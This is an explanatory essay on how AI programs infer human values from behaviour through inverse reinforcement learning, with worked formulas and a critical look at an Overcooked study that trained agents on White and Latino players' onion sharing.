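# Learning human values from observation, and whose values are learned

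## What it means to learn values by watching people

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to build programs that infer what people care about from evidence, mainly their choices. People now use programs to plan routes, answer personal questions and act for them. A designer who wants these programs to choose as their users would wish has to give them the users' values, whether by writing the values down, collecting people's judgements about particular cases, or letting the program infer the values from what people do.

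Suppose a robot helps in the kitchen of a shared house. Its designer might write a rule that it must never use food labelled with another tenant's name. Or the designer might describe a situation to the tenants, such as milk that expires tonight when its owner is away until Monday, and ask whether the robot should use it. Or the robot might spend a few weeks watching who borrows what from whom, and infer how much these tenants mind others using their food.

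Written rules fail in cases their author did not foresee. A robot that obeys the rule about names will let the milk go sour, which no tenant wants. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give this risk of misspecification as a main reason for learning values from demonstrations. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that a machine meant to serve human preferences should be able to learn them from human behaviour.

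Collected judgements cover more cases, and much current practice relies on them. The Moral Machine experiment gathered people's judgements about the ethics of self-driving cars. Chatbot developers ask raters which of two answers is better and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. But people give up nothing when they judge a described case, and somebody has to choose whom to ask. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current methods of training on such ratings for treating people's preferences as if everyone shared them and they never changed.

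Observation could avoid both problems, because behavior is plentiful and people often give something up to act as they do. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culturally-attuned AI* that if what is acceptable in one community is unacceptable in another, no single code will suit both, so a machine should learn the values of the place where it works by observation. Whether a machine can learn values from behavior depends first on what a value is.

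### Values, norms and preferences

A value is a lasting standard, such as thrift or helping others, by which a person ranks outcomes or ways of acting. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues borrow a working definition of values as "abstract concepts that guide behaviour" whose interpretation depends on context. Helping, for example, means something different in a kitchen than in a hospital. A value system is the relative weight that a person or group gives to several values when they conflict. Two tenants may both care about thrift and helping others but weigh them differently, so that only one would lend out their last egg.

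A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not each endorses it. According to *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), a person conforms because they believe that enough others in the community conform and that enough others expect them to. Much of this conformity comes from social pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) cites a theoretical result that punishment can stabilise conformity to any norm, including a costly and harmful one.

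A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee. It captures less than a value does, yet much of AI research defines values in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this practice to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, and disputes it. A gambler who returns to the slot machine every night has, judging by the choices alone, a strong preference for gambling, but may badly want to stop. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that preferences bundle values together with other signals. Economists have proposed repairs, such as excluding choices made under addiction or "laundering" preferences to correct for bias. Each repair needs a prior view about which choices count, and that view can't be found in a record of the choices.

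People's conduct, stated values and norms can all conflict. Suppose one housemate sincerely says that sharing matters to her but keeps her good olive oil in her bedroom. Another finds communal living a nuisance but leaves his oil on the common shelf because the others would grumble if he took it away. A robot that watched only the shelf would wrongly conclude that he values sharing and she doesn't.

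A person may share out of conviction, a sense of what the neighbours think, or both. House and colleagues had 255 adults in eight societies choose between keeping two rewards and giving one to an absent, anonymous peer. Among the American adults, 54 percent shared, compared with 20 percent among the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza of Tanzania. In seven of the societies, the researchers then asked which of two messages was more correct, one saying it was right to share or one saying it was right to keep both. People who chose the sharing message were more likely to have shared. So were people who lived among others who chose it, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own judgement.

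### From rewards to behaviour, and back again

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is, so spoiled milk might score minus five and a finished meal plus ten. A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human behaviour from which a program learns, and its trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions it contains.

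In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, and the program finds a policy by trying actions and keeping those that bring the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A University of Washington news release uses tennis as an example. A robot trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward whenever it scores a point, while one trained by IRL watches professionals play and infers that scoring points is one of their goals.

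The inference needs an assumption about how people act. In the classical version, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, the program assumes that the demonstrator acts to maximize expected total reward, and searches for a reward function whose best policy reproduces what the demonstrator did. That assumption is tolerable for a tennis professional on court but wrong for the gambler.

Both methods differ from plain imitation, which researchers call behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the case of an expert who supplies example routes through a city. A cloning program learns to turn right at a particular intersection, because the expert did. An IRL program asks what the expert might be trying to achieve by that turn, perhaps avoiding traffic. Close the street on the right and the cloning program has nothing useful to go on, whereas a program that has learned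 the cost of traffic can plan a new route. The advantage has a price. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), estimating the reward first can generalise better, but it usually requires a model of the environment, or access to the environment itself, and generally takes more computation. (The terminology is a little untidy here. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, counts IRL as a subcategory of imitation learning that asks a slightly different question.)

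A learned reward function is not yet a value. The robot may end up assigning a high number to "oil on the common shelf", but nothing links that number to generosity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards learned from human behaviour or feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values or ethical principles. Their method starts with a list of values that people have named for the domain, then learns what each value means in that domain and how heavily each person weighs it.

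### The analogy with children

Oliveira and colleagues, whose programs learned different degrees of generosity from White and Latino players of a cooking game, present their approach as modeled on how children learn. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, said in the University of Washington release that the team wanted to know whether an AI system could "learn values the way children do". Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist and co-author, said that parents mostly act the way they want their children to act, and that the resulting values are "more 'caught' than 'taught.'"

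Some of the evidence fits IRL well. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had intended. When children saw an adult pull apart a barbell-shaped toy and were given one too large for their hands, they understood the goal and found their own way to reach it, holding one end in both hands, gripping the other between their knees and pulling. Younger infants seem to reason from effort. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reports a study by Liu and colleagues in which an agent would climb a steep hill for one goal but refused to for another, and 10-month-olds expected it to prefer the goal it had climbed for. This is close to what an IRL program does when it infers a reward from how much effort someone will make.

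Goals are not the same as values, however, and for generosity the Washington team drew on *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), which tested 96 infants aged 19 months from the Seattle area. An unfamiliar man held up a piece of banana, a blueberry, half a grape or a piece of strawberry. For half the infants, he fumbled it onto a tray on the floor and reached for it but couldn't get it. For the others, he tossed it there deliberately and didn't try to get it back. In the first experiment, 14 of 24 infants picked up fruit and gave it to the man when he was reaching for it, compared with 1 of 24 when he wasn't. To make giving harder, the second experiment had parents bring their infants in just before a meal or snack, on average 2.2 hours after they had last eaten, compared with 1.3 hours in the first. Nine of 24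 infants still gave fruit to the reaching man, while none of the 24 in the comparison group did. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit to the reaching man did so on every trial and kept none for themselves.

The experiment measured giving, but it could not test whether infants learn generosity by watching, because the infants never saw anyone else share. The experimenters also made no spoken request and offered no thanks. The link to upbringing comes from a further analysis, which found that infants with siblings and infants from Asian or Latino families gave on more trials. Barragan and colleagues asked readers to treat this finding with caution. By the parents' reports, only 4 of the 96 infants were Asian and 6 were Latino (another 14 were multiracial), and the team had no data on family income or recordings of life at home. The university's release omits the caution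 and describes the research as showing that children from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism.

Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, came closer to testing the idea. They studied 163 parent-child pairs in the Boston area and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India, with children aged 3 to 8. At the researchers' request, some parents gave away nine of ten candies while their child watched, and others gave away one. The child then divided ten candies unseen behind a screen. Children in both places gave less after watching a stingy parent, but only the Indian children gave more after watching a generous one. Blake and colleagues suggest this may be because Indian families emphasize obedience while American families emphasize autonomy, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. The results also don't show whether the children absorbed a value or copied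 a number. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that children adopt whatever generosity they see.

Children also copy actions that a learner that infers goals would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as "overimitators", who reproduce even the steps they recognise as pointless and scold other children for skipping them. They pick up norms without instruction, sometimes from a single observation, and tend to conclude that a common behaviour must be the correct one. A program that treats frequent behaviour as valued behaviour makes the same inference.

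Children also learn values from what people tell them. House and colleagues showed children short videos of an adult who called one way of dividing rewards right and the other wrong, but didn't choose between them. In the six societies where they tried this, the generous message made children more likely to share and the selfish message made them less likely. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, lists the capacity to learn from testimony as a critical element of how people acquire morality, alongside starting points such as a newborn's distress at another newborn's cry. Children learn from correction too. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that infants both help and hit by their first birthday, and that their families respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval. In the vocabulary above, these signals are closer to reward than to demonstration.

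The analogy with children is weakest when it comes to reasons. Dahl and Srinivasan report that 3- and 4-year-olds typically say hitting is wrong even when no rule forbids it and adults allow it, and explain that hitting causes harm. Children that age can already disagree with the people they learned from, and new generations sometimes reject the moral views of older ones. A program that only fits a reward function to people's behavior has no comparable basis for disagreeing with them, and learning what people value is also different from adopting their values.

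### Two separate questions

Whether a program can infer values from behaviour is a separate question from whose behaviour it uses. The two are easy to confuse because a single experiment usually has to answer both. The tenant with the hidden olive oil illustrates the first question, since the robot has watched the right person and may still draw the wrong conclusion about her. The second question would remain even if the robot could interpret every act in that kitchen perfectly. If it runs only during the day, it will learn the values of whoever is at home then, and the tenants on day shifts will live with the result. Oliveira and colleagues had to decide whose behaviour to use before their programs learned anything. They grouped players by ethnic label, training one agent on those who identified as White and another on those who identified as Latino.

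## How a program infers a reward function from behaviour

To work out what a cook wants, a program first needs a description of the kitchen that covers which situations can arise, what the cook can do in each, and what tends to happen next. Most work on IRL writes this description as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a list of six things, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ).

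S is the set of states. In a cooking game, one state might be "holding an onion, two onions in the pot, other player empty-handed". A is the set of actions, such as stepping left or putting the onion down. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In a simple game, stepping left always moves the player left, but a real cook sometimes drops the onion. μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a soup worth 10 points that is three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If it matters whether the other player helped a minute ago, the designer has to include that in the state.

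A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Following it produces a trajectory, whose return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Many useful actions bring no immediate reward, so researchers use Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Picking up an onion earns no immediate reward, but its Q\* is high because the person can use the onion to make soup, which does earn a reward.

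### The problem Ng and Russell posed

Reinforcement learning starts with all six parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), including the reward function R, and computes a policy. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked what R is, given optimal behaviour and the other five parts of the MDP.

They began by working out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition for a finite set of states. If P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for the action the expert takes, and Pₐ is the table for some other action, then for every such alternative

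(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is a list of rewards, one per state, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state onward. Multiplying this by P₁ − Pₐ compares the future reward expected after the expert's action with that expected after the alternative. So the condition requires that the expert could not do better by switching actions in any state.

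If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds. Someone who is indifferent to every outcome has no reason to act differently, so this reward function explains any behaviour. Many less trivial reward functions fit too, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Among the reward functions that fit, they chose one that makes the expert's action better than the next best by as wide a margin as possible. They also capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Because the condition is a set of linear inequalities, linear programming, a standard technique, finds the answer efficiently. But a cook who cares slightly about soup may move around the kitchen in the same way as one who cares enormously, and Ng and Russell acknowledged that preferring a wide margin is a heuristic.

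A program that assumes optimal behaviour ignores how often a person chooses each option, which is the most informative part of the record. Suppose a player faces the same choice a hundred times, between cooking an onion and giving it to someone else, and gives it away 16 times. The program must conclude that the two options are exactly equally good, since otherwise an optimal player would do the same thing every time. It would reach the same conclusion if the player gave the onion away 50 times or 84 times.

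### Choosing the better option more often

Researchers call the assumed link between what people value and what they do a behavioural model. The usual replacement for perfect choice is one in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a|s) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q\*(s, a′))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. At β = 2, they pick an option worth one unit more than its only alternative about 88 percent of the time. Researchers call someone who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

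This is enough to put a number on the player's generosity. Let cooking the onion have a reward of 1 and giving it away a reward of w, and set β = 2. Each choice stands alone, so the value of an option is simply its reward. The model then gives

P(give) = exp(2w) / (exp(2w) + exp(2)).

The probability of cooking has the same denominator, with exp(2) on top. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves the odds of giving:

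P(give) / P(cook) = exp(2w) / exp(2) = exp(2w − 2).

The player gave away 16 onions and cooked 84, so the observed odds are 16/84, or 0.190. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

2w − 2 = ln(0.190) = −1.658,

so w = 1 − 0.829 = 0.171. To this player, on these assumptions, giving an onion away is worth about a sixth as much as cooking it. (The 16 is realistic. Oliveira and colleagues labelled 476 of their players' 2,958 onion deliveries as altruistic, which is also 16 percent.)

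This estimate of w is uncertain. If the player placed no value on giving (w = 0), the model would still predict about 12 gifts in 100, all of them mistakes, and this player gave only four more than that. With another hundred onions, the player might easily have given 10 or 22, which would have put w at −0.10 or 0.37. Assuming a different β would also change the w inferred from the same record.

The model also explains every departure from the better option in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise and is not itself a model of learning or exploration. If a newcomer hands over an onion just to see what happens, the formula provides no way to distinguish that from a slip or a kindness.

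### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real behaviour comes in long sequences, and a program has to estimate many rewards at once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same exponential idea to whole trajectories. If R(ζ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory ζ, then

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. There is no separate β here, because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling every reward. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match what the demonstrators did on average, and the principle selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond those the data require.

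Scoring whole trajectories can give different results from scoring one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that scores one action at a time splits the probability equally at each junction, so it predicts that a driver will take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Its predictions change for the drive back from B to A, even though the routes are still equally good. The maximum-entropy model scores whole routes and gives each a probability of one third in both directions.

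The program infers a reward function by repeatedly correcting a guess. It computes the policy that the guess implies and compares how often the policy and the humans visit each state. It then raises the reward of states that the humans visit more often than the policy does, lowers the reward of those they visit less often, and repeats the process with the corrected rewards.

In the keep-or-give example, β stays at 2 and the reward for cooking stays at 1. The loop starts at w = 1, which makes giving as good as cooking. The implied policy gives away half the onions, but the player gave away 16 percent, so the loop lowers w by the difference, 0.34, to 0.66. The policy now gives away 34 percent, and the same update lowers w to 0.48. The policy then gives away 26 percent, and w drops to 0.38. The steps keep shrinking until w settles at 0.17, which matches the algebraic answer.

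The size of each correction comes from calculus. Let L be the average log-probability of the human trajectories. For one trajectory, log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − log Z. A small increase in the reward of state s raises R(ζ) in proportion to the number of times the humans visit s. It also raises log Z, in proportion to the number of visits the model expects. The gradient of L, its rate of change as the reward of s changes, is therefore

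∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)],

where μ_D(s) is the humans' average number of visits to s and E[μ(s)] is the expected number under the current reward. When the two match in every state, the gradient is zero and the program stops.

Finding the expected visits takes the most computation, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them all. It first works backwards from the end of the journey to find how likely each action is in each state. It then works forwards from the starting point, calculating the probability of being in each state at each step, and adds up these probabilities to get the expected visits.

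They tried the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, far too many for each to have its own reward, so they described roads by 22 features, which are numbers that record properties of a state. These covered the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between segments. The program learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the trips, then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination. On average, its predicted routes shared 79 percent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77 percent for the model that chooses afresh at each junction and 72 percent for always predicting the fastest route. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward function, so the test could only measure how well the learned one predicts routes,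 which is weaker evidence of what the drivers care about than a direct comparison of the two functions would be.

The 2008 method suits worlds where actions have predictable results. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when chance plays a large part, the method favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because it maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world. Later versions count only the randomness in the person's own choices, known as causal entropy, and model the person as maximising reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Skalse and Abate defend this model on the grounds that the bonus roughly captures people's reluctance to rely on plans that leave no room for mistakes. For example, a traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route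 with several changes, because one missed connection would spoil the faster plan.

### Using a neural network for the reward

The taxi program computed the reward of a road segment as a weighted sum of its features:

r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ₂₂f₂₂

A weighted sum can't express a value that depends on a combination of circumstances. Someone might enjoy giving food to a hungry guest and dislike pressing it on a full one. With one weight for "gives food" and another for "guest is hungry", the program adds the same amount for the gift in both cases. The designer could add a feature for the combination, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

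Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network g, so that r = g(f, θ), where f is the list of features and θ now stands for all the network's weights. The loop stays the same except for the last step. The difference in visits shows which way each state's reward should move, and the program has to turn this into changes to the weights. The chain rule of calculus does so:

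∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂g(f(s), θ)/∂θ,

with the sum running over all states. The second factor measures how much each weight affects the reward of state s. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes it. The weighted sum is the special case of a network with a single layer.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this in artificial grid worlds, where they knew the true reward because they had written it. They generated demonstrations from an optimal policy and made 30 percent of the actions random. In one world every square was red or blue, and the features of a square were the colours in the three-by-three block around it. The true reward was positive if exactly four of the nine squares were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because turning a given square blue always changes the sum by the same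 amount. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the map of rewards with high accuracy. Another non-linear method, which estimates rewards by their similarity to known examples, gave inaccurate estimates for colour patterns it had not encountered. In a second world with a simpler reward, however, that method needed fewer demonstrations than the network.

Oliveira and colleagues used this deep version to train their agents on the cooking game. Because the players were people, the researchers had no true reward to check the result against.

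### What the features leave out

The reward of a state depends only on its features, whether g is a weighted sum or a network, so two states with the same features get the same reward even if people behave very differently in them. The program therefore cannot learn a value that has no corresponding feature, even from unlimited data.

Suppose the player with the hundred onions has a strict sense of fairness and gives one away whenever the other player is behind on points, but never otherwise. The other player is behind in 16 of the hundred choices. A program with no feature for the score receives a record of 16 gifts in 100 and infers that w is 0.17, as before. It describes a consistently fair person as someone who cares little for giving and does it mostly by accident. If the score were among its features, the program could have inferred that the player values giving more than cooking when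 the other player is behind, and much less otherwise.

The program can also mistake a feature that correlates with a missing value for the value itself. Perhaps some taxi drivers take the road along the river because their passengers like the view. None of the 22 features records scenery, so the program would attribute the drivers' choice to the road's type or its number of lanes. Its predictions might still be good in Pittsburgh, but it would also recommend roads of that type in a city where they run past warehouses. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out some of the relevant features can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad by the true reward.

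A network can build its own features from raw data, so that a designer does not have to choose them by hand. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this by giving a larger network only the objects or colours on each square. It needed more demonstrations than the network with hand-made features, but its performance approached that network's as the number of demonstrations grew. Oliveira and colleagues point out that learned features may be hard to interpret, which makes it harder to tell what the program has learned to value. A network also cannot recover information that the recording omits. If a player gives onions away because of a promise made before the game began, the game's record does not include the promise.

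### Copying behaviour and asking for comparisons

From the hundred onions, a behaviour-cloning program would store the frequency, 16 percent, whereas an IRL program stores w. The two programs would behave identically in the same kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that cloning would also have produced an agent for each group that matched the group's average behaviour.

But suppose cooking an onion now earns 2 instead of 1. The cloning program still gives away 16 in 100. The IRL program recalculates:

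P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 × (2 − 0.171))) ≈ 0.025

It now gives away two or three. Ng and Russell had this sort of case in mind when they called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, a line that The Gradient quotes. But the new prediction is right only if the person's w and β stay the same when the stakes rise, and the original hundred onions offer no evidence about that.

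A program can also learn a reward function from comparisons. A researcher shows someone two recorded trajectories and asks which is better, as chatbot developers do with pairs of answers. The same choice model applies, with R₁ and R₂ as the total rewards of the two trajectories:

P(prefers the first) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. A demonstrator chooses from all possible trajectories, while someone making a comparison chooses between two. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt both demonstration-based and comparison-based algorithms to learn values.

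Comparisons have the advantage that the researcher chooses the options, and so can ask about situations that seldom or never occur in ordinary behaviour. Gleave and Toyer note that this can resolve ambiguity that demonstrations leave, but takes more mental effort from the user. Demonstrations can require no extra effort, as when a car manufacturer learns from how its customers already drive.

People also make errors when they compare trajectories. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated short-sighted judges, who gave too little weight to the later part of each trajectory. Fitting the rationality parameter β to these judges, instead of using a default value, made the learned reward substantially more accurate, but only within a limited range of short-sightedness. Outside that range, even an idealised benchmark method could not recover the reward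 well.

People may also judge differently from how they act. For example, the player who gave away 16 onions in 100 might watch pairs of clips, one showing a chef who shares an onion and the other a chef who cooks it, and prefer the sharing chef 60 times in 100. With β = 2, these comparisons give w = 1.20, which means that sharing is worth more than cooking, whereas the player's own actions gave w = 0.17. Both estimates come from the same formula, which provides no way to decide which one is the player's value.

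## The Overcooked experiment with White and Latino players

Oliveira and colleagues recorded 300 adults in the United States playing a simplified online version of the video game Overcooked between November 2021 and September 2022. Of these players, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier work in cultural psychology, the researchers expected the Latino players to share more. They then trained one agent on each group's play to see whether it would learn to be as generous as that group.

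### From a worldwide plan to one game

Rao's team originally planned a much larger project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it with a $233,999 grant that ran from 2020 to 2022. According to the grant page, *Growing AI within a Culture*, large numbers of people from cultures across the world would "raise" AI systems in online virtual worlds, in different languages. The agents would learn by watching people and by interacting with them. In the published study, both groups lived in the same country and the agents learned only from recordings.

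The subtitle of a first version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), referred to implicit learning of "human value systems". The published subtitle has "altruistic cultural values" instead, which is closer to what the experiment tested, because a value system involves several values and the game measures one. The claims in the abstract also became more modest. The description of constructing a universal moral code for AI changed from "difficult or even impossible" in 2023 to "challenging" in 2025, and what the preprint called a first demonstration that agents could learn values in this way became a "proof-of-concept". The published paper also includes a task in which the agents decide whether to donate money.

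PLOS One received the manuscript in February 2025 and published it on December 9. Three months earlier, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) reported that Meltzoff intended the work only as an initial proof of concept. Rao predicted in the University of Washington release that the approach would scale with more data, and more varied data, about each culture. He also suggested that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there, but the study did not test either idea.

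### Two kitchens and a bridge

Two chefs work in separate kitchens. Each fetches onions from a store, puts three in a pot, fills a bowl with the soup and delivers it on their own side for 10 points. The left chef's onion store is close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for every onion. The left chef can leave an onion for the right chef on a square between the kitchens, which the researchers call the cooperation bridge, but this takes time that the left chef could have spent cooking. Each chef has a separate score, and both scores and the clock stay on the screen throughout.

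The second chef was always a bot, but the researchers did not tell the players this. When the bot worked in the right-hand kitchen, it called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed, and an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge.

Before playing, everyone had to show in a tutorial that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. They then played three 60-second rounds. In round 1, players had the easy kitchen on the left. In round 2, they moved to the right, and the software randomly gave half of them a bot that left onions on the bridge for them and the other half a bot that never did. In round 3, they were back on the left, with the bot again asking for help. Round 1 therefore measures how people treat a stranger who has not yet done anything for or against them, and comparing round 3 with round 1 shows how a minute of help, or of no help,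 changed their behavior.

How to interpret a shared onion depends partly on how the players understood the game. Joseph describes two chefs who "compete for points", whereas San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) calls the game cooperative. The stated goal, to cook as many soups as possible, fits the first description better, and the calls for help fit the second. Such framing can affect how people play. In the trust game, a standard experiment, one person sends money and the other decides how much to return. Oliveira and colleagues cite a finding that Maasai men in East Africa play this game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

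The researchers measured only behaviour, and they list as a limitation that they did not examine what players believed about the other chef or intended towards it. A player who guessed that the other chef was a bot could ignore its calls without being ungenerous, and another might have taken the exclamation mark for an instruction. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), who also use an Overcooked kitchen in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that the same act can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate.

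Generosity also cost the players no money. They received a flat payment whatever their score. On Prolific, the platform that supplied two-thirds of them, it was $2 for about ten minutes. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have widened the difference between the groups. Evidence from similar workers suggests that it at least increased sharing. *Economic Games on the Internet* compared play for no money with play for up to $1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another of the platforms the Washington team used. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, average donations fell when the money was real. Earlier laboratory studies had found the same drop, and found that raising the stakes further made no difference. So the players would probably have given away fewer onions if each soup had earned them a few cents, though it is harder to guess whether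 the gap between the two groups would have narrowed.

### What the players did

In round 1, White players shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino players shared 0.24. An analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, gave F = 11.81. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

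Players differed much more within each group than the groups differed from each other. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, was 0.21 for White players and 0.28 for Latino players. Each figure is larger than the group's average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, this means that many players shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. An F of 11.81 with 300 players implies that ethnicity accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing, with the other 96 percent lying within the two groups. Guesses about a player's ethnicity based on how many onions they shared would therefore often be wrong. Joseph's statement that altruistic responses were "far more pronounced" among the Latino players is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

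The measure also makes slow cooking look partly like generosity. A player who passes one onion and delivers two soups scores 0.5, while a faster player who passes one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25.

Latino players shared more than White players in round 1, and the difference was statistically significant. In round 2 the players were on the receiving side and had nothing to share. In round 3 the Latino players still tended to share more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

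Players the bot had helped in round 2 shared far more in round 3 than in round 1 (F = 26.89), an increase that Oliveira and colleagues describe as "two times more shared onions per soup delivered". Players it had not helped shared about as much as before (F = 0.61). These separate tests don't directly test the difference between the two groups, but random assignment and such a wide contrast make it hard to doubt that the help also changed how people played.

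The effect was also large for this experiment. The average across all players in round 1 was about 0.18 onions per soup, and random assignment should have put both halves near that figure at the start. If the helped players doubled it, one minute of help added about 0.18 onions per soup, compared with a gap of 0.10 between White and Latino players.

That makes it difficult to treat a player's behaviour in round 1 as expressing a fixed value. One possible explanation for the rise is that people were returning a favour. Trafton (2026), in *Would you return a favor?*, reports that strangers in experimental games generally take turns and reciprocate by default. In experiments by Alicia Chen and Rebecca Saxe at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people stopped expecting this when they knew that one person had higher status than the other, and instead expected whoever had been generous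 first to keep being generous. The kitchen game gave players no information about status, so reciprocity would be the natural response. Another possible explanation is that the players had learned what people do in this game and went along with it, which would make their sharing closer to a norm. Oliveira and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they compare the rise to behavioural accommodation, people's tendency to adjust their behaviour to that of others.

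A third possibility is that players learned in round 2 how tiresome the long walk is, which made them sympathetic. The results are evidence against this as a full explanation, because players with the selfish bot did even more of the walking but did not become more generous.

Villin and Dimitrakakis offer a compact way to say what is at stake. They model an altruistic agent's reward in a two-player game as

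R = r(own) + λ × r(other),

where r(own) is what the agent wants for itself, r(other) is what the other player wants, and λ is the agent's altruism level. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the other player, at λ = 1 it cares about both equally, and a negative λ means that it gains from the other's losses. They assume that λ stays the same whoever the agent is dealing with, and they describe this as a simplification that keeps the setting manageable. The helped players do not fit it. Either their λ rose within a couple of minutes, or they had held a conditional value all along, something like "help people who help", which a single number cannot express.

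The Washington team trained its agents only on round 1, the round in which the two groups clearly differed. This excluded the effect of the bot's behaviour in round 2, but it also meant the agents could not learn how either group responds to kindness.

### Training the four agents

The researchers extracted every "trace" from each player's minute in round 1. A trace starts when the player picks up an onion and ends when they drop it on the bridge or in their own pot. The researchers deleted the moments when the player stood still, which removes idle time and also any hesitation between pot and bridge. The result was 2,958 traces, about ten per player, of which 476 ended on the bridge.

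These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages for the same round. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups, so the traces imply nearly 0.6 shared onions per soup, about three times the players' average of 0.18. Part of the explanation may be that some players gave onions away but never finished a soup, so a per-soup figure can't be calculated for them. Oliveira and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

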